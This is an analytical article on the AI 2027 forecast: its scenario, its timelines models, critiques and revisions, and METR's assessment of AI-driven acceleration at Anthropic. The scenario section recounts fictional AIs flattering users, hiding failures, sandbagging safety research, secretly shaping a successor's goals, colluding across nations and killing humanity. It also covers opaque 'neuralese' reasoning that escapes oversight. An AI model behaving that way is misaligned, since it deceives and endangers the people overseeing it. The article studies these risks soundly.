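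| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 | Extrapolation, raised to allow for AI's own help |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | – | Judgement |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder | 4 | Model |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute | 10 | Model |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 25 | Model |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 appears to sabotage safety research | 50 | Model for the speed, judgement for the sabotage |
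| October 2027 | A committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4 | – | Judgement |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence, in the race ending | – | Model |
| 2028 to 2030 | Robots transform the economy | – | Mostly judgement |

"Model" in the last column means that Kokotajlo and colleagues calculated a date or a multiplier, although they had to guess many of the inputs. They consider their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than what follows, because it extends existing trends in computation, algorithms and test scores. During 2027 the story's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

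The first modelled milestone, the superhuman coder, can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. To estimate when it would arrive, the authors extrapolated METR's time horizons, assuming that growth would keep accelerating. On that assumption, by March 2027 an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. For each later milestone, they estimated how long humans alone would take to reach it from the previous one, then shortened that time to account for AI's help.

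The multipliers are small compared with the size of the AI workforce. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before. Choosing good experiments also takes judgement, which Agent-3 still lacks.

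Sceptics think this bottleneck is much tighter. As Astral Codex Ten summarises their argument, AI can't use scarce chips much better than people do until it is smarter than human researchers, so an intelligence explosion can't get it to that level. The authors reply that many small gains are possible with the same chips, for instance from researchers who think faster, and that these gains compound. They asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra computation, and most said somewhat faster. Those answers support the claim that research can speed up without more chips, but a takeoff in one year also requires the gains to compound faster than new ideas become harder to find. Lifland considers this very plausible but very uncertain.

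### A theft and a hidden goal

In mid-2026 the story's leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain and short of chips. In February 2027, Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2 in under two hours. By August DeepCent is only two months behind, though its multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25.

The theft removes most of OpenBrain's lead, so when the safety team later asks for a pause, the company's leaders answer that China would overtake them. With a six-month lead, they could have paused for a few months and still been ahead.

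The other source of danger is how OpenBrain trains its models. Developers can't write goals directly into a neural network, so they reward behaviour that looks good and hope the right goals develop. In the story, OpenBrain mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and gives much less weight to honesty. The training process can't distinguish honest claims from ones that only look honest, except in a few areas where it can check the answers. Agent-3 learns to flatter its users and cover up failures, but it doesn't plot against the company. Agent-4 goes through more intense training and develops goals of its own, such as continuing its research and gaining influence. It secretly tries to give its successor these goals instead of the ones OpenBrain intended.

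The authors call this account "best-guess speculation". Lifland recalled giving these particular goals a chance of perhaps 10 or 20%, and said that any specific set of goals would have been unlikely. The chance that an AI's goals conflict with human ones could be much higher, since there are many ways for that to happen.

The scenario also depends heavily on an assumed change in how AI models reason. In 2025, they reasoned in text that people could read. From March 2027, the story's Agent-3 instead feeds long lists of numbers back into itself, a method the authors call "neuralese". This could carry over 1,000 times more information than text, but people can't follow it. In 2025, the authors knew of no leading company that used the method in its best models, and they expected it to become worthwhile by April 2027. They say that if the first AI systems to do AI research still reasoned mostly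 in English that accurately reflected their thinking, people would notice misaligned goals much more easily and the story would be more optimistic.

### Two endings from one vote

In September 2027, OpenBrain is using Agent-3 to test its successor, Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been holding back. Other tests also raise alarms, but they are prone to false alarms. OpenBrain's safety researchers describe the evidence in an internal memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times*. In October a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4, and the story splits in two depending on which side wins.

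In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to officials who see nothing wrong. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is directing a huge build-up of robots and factories. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a peace treaty that secretly serves them both. In mid-2030 the AI they created together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

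In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess, but Agent-4 keeps running for now. OpenBrain cuts the channel that copies of Agent-4 use to share their thoughts and brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question isolated copies until their answers contradict each other. The company then shuts down Agent-4 and trains a model that reasons in English. This model makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead. To restore it, the president gives the company most of the computing power of its American rivals. Humans stay in control, though in practice control rests with a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials.

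In the slowdown ending, superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. The team tried to write an ending in which a few months were not enough to make AI safe and the world slowed down for longer, but Lifland said they couldn't make the international politics believable. He agreed that humanity gets lucky in several places in the hopeful ending. The team prefers the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but doesn't endorse many of the other choices in either ending.

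### How the 2025 predictions turned out

Writing for the AI Futures Project in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the part of the story set in 2025. For each numerical prediction they estimated a pace, where 100% meant the world was moving as fast as the story and 50% meant half as fast. Their overall estimate was about 65%. In July they added that newer data pointed to about 75%.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
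|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Uplift from AI in AI research | Rising through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it began |

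The largest clear miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The best score started at 72% and rose by 2.5 points, while the authors had expected a rise of 13. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 were also too optimistic, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain these misses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

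The uplift result matters more for the rest of the scenario because the 2027 multipliers build on it. Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that AI helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote the scenario. Most of the shortfall comes from that lower starting point.

Coding time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the scenario's original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error. The valuation gap has probably closed since the grading. In the scenario, OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion by early 2026. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion that March, and by September it was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (Reuters, 2026).

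Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on pace, but these are easier to grade generously than numerical ones. For example, they had predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants, and they counted this as correct partly because OpenAI's launch material showed its agent booking a trip. They had also predicted that programmers would give coding agents instructions through Slack or Teams. They didn't see an especially large amount of this, but still considered the prediction right in spirit because agents were working more independently.

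The authors graded their own predictions. They decided how to group them, and they had to estimate the outcomes for uplift and the size of training runs because companies don't publish those figures. In their favour, they put every numerical prediction and its result in a public spreadsheet, and they chose a less flattering headline figure than they could have. Anyone who wants an outside check can start with revenue, valuations and test scores, which don't depend on the authors' estimates.

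### Why the average matters

The 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the exact method. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To see how the results can differ so much, suppose that a forecast contains five predictions about computation, all exactly on pace, and one about uplift, at 20% of the pace. The average over predictions is 87%, but the average over categories is 60%.

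Lifland and Kokotajlo think the category average is the better guide. Predictions on the same subject tend to succeed or fail together, so counting each one separately can give a single fact too much weight. On the other hand, averaging by category gives one uncertain estimate of uplift as much influence as a whole group of computation figures. (The 75% announced in July reflects newer data. It only happens to match the February mean.)

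The choice of average changes the dates considerably. In the scenario, the takeoff begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives at the end of that year, 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, these intervals become about 32 and 51 months, which agrees with the authors' own range of late 2027 to mid-2029. The other rows apply the same calculation to the other averages.

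| Pace compared with the story | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

All these dates assume that the pace of 2025 continues and also applies to an intelligence explosion, which nobody has yet observed. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computation and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years. When they allowed for this slowdown, the 65% pace gave a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

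## The calculations behind AI 2027 and how the dates have moved

The 2027 date began as Kokotajlo's judgement, but the AI Futures Project also published a model that anyone could run and alter. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used it in *Timelines Forecast* to estimate when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the best of those engineers. The AI would not have to decide which experiments are worth running.

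### Extending a trend or adding up gaps

The first of the model's two methods projects METR's time horizon forward until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need. In March 2025 the starting point was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic both chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's seven months for 2019 to 2025 and its 3.5 months for the latest models.

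Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about the required task length. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work. Lifland thought six months would be enough for real tasks timed on the best people, but raised this to ten years for METR's tasks and its way of timing people. His 80% range was one month to 1,200 years. They gave similar weight to two growth patterns, one with a steady doubling time and one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows what their middle values imply before any further adjustment.

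| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Required 80% horizon | 10 work-years | 1.5 work-months |
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 16.3 | 10 |
| Arrival with steady doublings | April 2031 | December 2028 |
| Arrival if each doubling takes 10% less time | April 2028 | August 2027 |

Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than the public ones METR had tested. Finally, they allowed for AI speeding up AI research. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model's successor, Lifland's middle settings give September 2028 for steady doublings and January 2027 for shrinking ones. Allowing for this speedup therefore moved the date nearly three years earlier in the steady case and about a year and a half earlier in the other.

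The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR scores automatically. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the best human would average 1.5 with eight hours per task. At the time, the best AI scored about 0.6, and an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. A model with that score would still lack much of what an engineer's job requires, so the forecasters estimated how long each missing ability would take to develop. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The figures below are medians, in months of progress at the pace of 2024.

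| What the AI still has to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handle very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or precise instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Manage several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learn skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Become fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
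| Close any gap the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

This method gave median dates of 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's, a spread of five years. After the forecasters considered influences outside the models, such as geopolitics, their medians became 2030, 2028 and 2033.

Many of those numbers rested on little evidence. For the third row, Lifland asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine three guessed ranges and decided that the result, 0.8 to 45 months, seemed roughly right. He also wrote that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him but had affected real work less than he expected, which is a reason to take the larger FutureSearch figure seriously.

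### A curve that reaches every target

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. His main target was the curve with shrinking doublings. Suppose that the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time. The time needed for n doublings is then

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total stays below 50 months however large n becomes. The curve therefore passes every possible target before 50 months, when the horizon becomes infinite.

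| Horizon reached, starting from 15 minutes | Doublings | Months with steady doublings | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| About 6 work-weeks | 10 | 50 | 33 |
| About 1 work-year | 13 | 65 | 37 |
| About 1,000 work-years | 23 | 115 | 46 |
| About 1 million work-years | 33 | 165 | 48 |

On the shrinking curve, going from a one-year horizon to a million-year horizon takes only 11 months. The required horizon therefore has little effect on the forecast date, even though Lifland's and Jurkovic's choices differed by a factor of 80. The starting horizon hardly matters either, since an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would still pass one year within 50 months. According to titotal, a Reddit user who put that starting value into the actual simulation got a median of 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

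In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland gave two arguments for expecting such a curve. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite horizon, which steady doublings can't reach in a finite time. Second, the skills that help with long tasks, such as planning and correcting mistakes, carry over from one long task to another, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should require less new ability than doubling it from one minute to two.

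Some of the dispute comes from two meanings of "horizon". If a task's length stands for its difficulty, an infinite horizon sounds impossible, because some task will always be too hard. Lifland instead measures length by the time people need to do the task, so an infinite horizon requires only that the AI can do whatever people can do, reliably enough and at an acceptable speed and cost.

His first argument is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show when the bend starts or why each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 2%. Lifland has conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that the original reasoning was underdeveloped. He still thinks he should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than his original 45%.

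### Fits, bugs and a misleading graph

METR's data were compatible with very different forecasts. In the critique, titotal fitted two upward-bending curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 available points, and they fitted about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With other assumptions about which points to trust, titotal drew six possible futures in which the superhuman coder arrives within a year, within ten years or never. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited the project's own blog.

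The simulation did not directly use the RE-Bench curve. Instead, the forecasters entered their own ranges for when AI would reach the top score, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. They had also chosen the curve's ceiling of 2.0. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the curve levelled off close to the scores AI had at the time. Lifland replied that such a low ceiling made no sense because known solutions already scored 1.0, and that adjusting a fitted curve by judgement was reasonable. He agreed that the write-up should have made the adjustment clear, and that the model might be better without RE-Bench.

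Another check was to run the model backwards, which implied that AI had already sped up research much more than the forecasters believed. The cause was a bug in how the code filled in the speedup for the years between the present and the superhuman coder. Suppose that AI multiplies research speed by 1.1 today and by 8.5 at the end. The forecasters meant the part above 1 to grow at a constant percentage rate, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code applied a constant rate to the whole multiplier instead, which gives 3.06. Fixing this moved Lifland's median about nine months later.

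The most embarrassing error was a graph in *AI 2027* that showed METR's data with a curve rising steeply to a superhuman coder in March 2027. The curve did not come from the simulation. Its caption gave each doubling as 15% easier, while the simulation used 10%, and the original version put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions of the graph with new AI models added. After titotal asked about the curve, Lifland compared it with simulation runs that reached the milestone in March 2027, agreed that it was not representative, and apologised. New models that landed near the curve were therefore weak evidence of how well the forecast was doing.

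Lifland had already begun revising the model in May 2025, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change allowed for improvements becoming harder to find over time, and by itself added 13 months to the median of the time-horizon method. According to the AI Futures Project, the corrections together moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029. They also cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

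A 30% chance is still high enough to matter, but the forecast had looked only a little over two years ahead and was corrected by more than two years. From this, titotal concluded that people should not base their lives on a model without strong theory or a good match to past data, and should prefer plans that would still work if they were badly wrong about AI. The AI Futures Project agreed that plans should be robust but added that they must also work if AI arrives early. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, who acts on some view of the future of AI even if she refuses to put a number on it. This is a fair defence of making estimates, but a weaker defence of reporting them from a simulation whose most influential inputs are guesses, since readers may mistake the graphs for measurements. *Timelines Forecast* has carried a disclaimer since December 2025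 saying that it relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its separate timelines and takeoff models with a single model that follows an AI company through three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, and the model converts it into an amount of effective compute. The model then calculates when the company will reach that amount, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for help from AI. In the second stage, AI also acquires research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third stage, AI carries out all the research and improves itself, which may or may not produce an intelligence explosion.

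In the third stage, better research taste gets more progress out of each experiment, but each further improvement is harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh that difficulty, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* assumed that each took about 0.7 times as long. In the new model's middle case, research taste alone is not enough to shorten the doublings, and each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the old model. More chips and better coding can still add to progress when taste alone is not enough.

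After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and that he didn't expect much evidence about takeoff in the next year.

The rapid takeoff in *AI 2027* also depends on AI research running 2,500 times faster than it would without AI by the time superintelligence arrives. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* shows one way to reach that figure through four improvements, each of which would be remarkable on its own. AI would have to choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid bugs that waste half of them, and use 25 times less computation per experiment (10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500).

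The blog adds that AI would have to make almost all this progress inside the laboratory. Waymo's developers, for example, only discovered that their self-driving cars would honk at one another through the night after renting a car park in San Francisco. An AI that has to master business or biology in a few months would have little time to make such discoveries. This objection is stronger against a takeoff to superintelligence in every field than against the automation of coding, because a company can test automated coding on its own work.

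The new model's middle run reached the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model's run with shrinking doubling times. About two of those years came from assuming less help from AI before full automation. Slower growth in chips and staff added roughly one year, and so did accounting for the computation used in experiments. The remaining year came from revised estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows. Improvements to the model thus changed the forecast more than events since April did.

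The new model remained very sensitive to the shape of the horizon curve. Kokotajlo found that steady doublings would delay his Automated Coder date by five years, to 2034, though a shorter doubling time of about four months would bring it back to 2030. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing only the setting that controls whether doublings get easier could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note suggests that the time horizon is too poorly defined to pin this setting down, and prefers to work from uplift, the speed-up that people get from AI. Its model leaves out superexponential growth and still puts nearly full automation of AI research around 2032. So a date in the early 2030s doesn't require the disputed curve, but one in 2027 or 2028 needs either that curve or some other reason to expect faster progress.

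### The uplift calculation

Kokotajlo wrote in December that he would prefer to extrapolate coding uplift but lacked the data. By August 2026 he thought he had enough data to try. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a calculation that uses three inputs and needs no simulation.

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives engineers no help, so the quantity to watch is the uplift minus 1. If an engineer works twice as fast with AI, that quantity is 1. If she works 20 times as fast, it is 19. The calculation assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

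months to go = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Subtracting 1 from each uplift gives 1 and 19, and going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, these take about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The other rows change one input at a time.

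| Present uplift | Doubling time | Target uplift | Months to go | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |

The target of 32 comes from the full AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because the model doesn't account for AI completing coding tasks in less efficient ways than people do. Using 32 instead of 20 delays the forecast date by less than four months. By contrast, forecasters using time horizons couldn't agree whether the target was a month or ten years, which are almost seven doublings apart.

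The present uplift is much less certain. An earlier METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The average answer in Anthropic's internal survey of April 2026 was 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for all the labour in AI research, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher. The forecast shifts by more than two and a half years between the lowest and highest coding figures.

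The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, or more than three and a half doublings, about one every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

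Employees may overestimate how much a tool helps them, especially when their own company makes it. If they always report twice the true gain, the growth rate is still correct, and the forecast is off by only one doubling, or 5 months. If their overestimates have grown as the models improved, part of the measured growth isn't real and the error is larger. A few months of surveys at one company can't distinguish between these cases. Uplift is a better basis for a forecast than time horizon, but so far there is less data on it.

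The group also tried a third method, based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method without knowing the other methods' results.

### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

The table shows how the two main forecasters' medians moved. The first row uses slightly different milestones, AGI for Kokotajlo and the superhuman coder for Lifland. That summer, Zvi's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* noted Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028. The other rows, from December 2025 on, are for the Automated Coder.

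| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring to summer 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | New model with less help from AI before full automation and slower growth in chips and staff |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; for Kokotajlo, also a shorter required horizon |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added as methods; events running at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027* |

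Before April, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo then shortened the estimate to 4 months. Going from a one-hour horizon to a work-year takes 11 doublings, so if the doubling time stays constant, this change brings the work-year horizon forward by more than 16 months. In April they also gave some weight to the rapid spread of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

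Alongside the August medians, Lifland and colleagues published the dates by which they see a 10% and a 90% chance that an Automated Coder will exist, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| August 2026 forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
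| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters use the same model, and all see at least a 10% chance of the Automated Coder arriving by mid-2027. They disagree most about how much longer it would take if the early dates pass. Kokotajlo thinks it would follow soon, while Lifland thinks it could take decades longer.

Newspapers reported the December revision in January 2026. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Croatian news site tportal, relaying the Guardian's story, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence around 2034. tportal did mention that 2027 had been only the most likely year.

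The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained "substantial errors". One error was comparing the old mode with a new median, which made Lifland's date appear to slip five years, from 2027 to 2032, when his median had moved by only about two. Several papers had also presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site had calculated them from Lifland's settings. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. Three months later, Kokotajlo's median had moved back to mid-2028, reversing the direction reported in the January headlines.

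The changes in Kokotajlo's dates look more like updating than like making excuses. Forecasters who use their evidence properly can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would make it now. If a forecast slips by a year every year, its revisions are predictable, but Kokotajlo's median moved later twice and then earlier twice. The changes also came with stated reasons that outsiders could dispute.

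The size of the changes is harder to defend. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years between December and August, although it was never more than four years away. Someone planning around it would have had to change their plans twice. The December revision came mainly from fixing the model rather than from news, so the original results had been less reliable than they looked. Lifland had partly protected himself against this. In April 2025 his preferred model gave December 2028, but he chose 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't yet found, and he later thought the extra time was justified. He made a similar adjustment in December, from late 2030 to mid-2032. By August his median was January 2030, earlier than both of those dates.

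The August forecasts also differ in how soon events could count against them. Kokotajlo gave only a 10% chance that there will still be no Automated Coder in April 2030 if development goes ahead at full speed. Lifland gave the same chance for October 2070.

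## November 2026: is AI already speeding up AI research?

When Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts in August 2026, they had to estimate from outside how much AI was helping the companies that build it. Some evidence from inside the companies came out in November. METR published an assessment of Anthropic on the 5th, and OpenAI released new figures about its own research on the 18th. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027 on the 10th. Well-informed people who read these documents still disagreed about how fast AI was improving, and why.

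### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a small team inside Anthropic, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training, computing power, headcount and test results. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR called the estimate very uncertain and wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

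The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the capability index. METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But that interval covers only one way of analysing the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

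METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 may be too low. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam favours something like the first explanation and thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

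The result also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's own estimate was 1.7 before METR added the newest data. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the internal models rule that out.

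METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. Staff told METR that AI helped mostly as an assistant and seldom did research on its own. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

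According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave those polls very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because METR's own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

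The remaining evidence is mixed. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, so METR's estimate could be too low. But the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

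### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially valuable and could give rivals a roadmap, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

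Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress, and pointed out that OpenAI had published far more detail. This is a good answer to part of McCandlish's argument. A description of a new training method could help a competitor, but a competitor would learn little about how to build agents from a table of how often they succeed at tasks of different lengths.

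METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. Publishing the evidence might therefore not have ended the disagreement, but outsiders could have seen what it was about.

METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. After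 reading her colleagues' report, Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said she thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

Later assessments may contain more information. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the company may redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design.

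### From a speed-up to a date

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) began turning METR's estimate into a forecast by separating AI's contribution from everything else. They concluded that AI's contribution alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. If the index rises 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raises the speed to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

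That is much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In July, Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If each line was as good as before, he calculated, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. (Some of his colleagues disagreed.)

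*My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain is smaller because engineering is only one part of research labour, experiments also need chips, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress. If that share is 70%, doubling the rate at which algorithms improve would make overall progress 1.7 times as fast (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 = 1.7).

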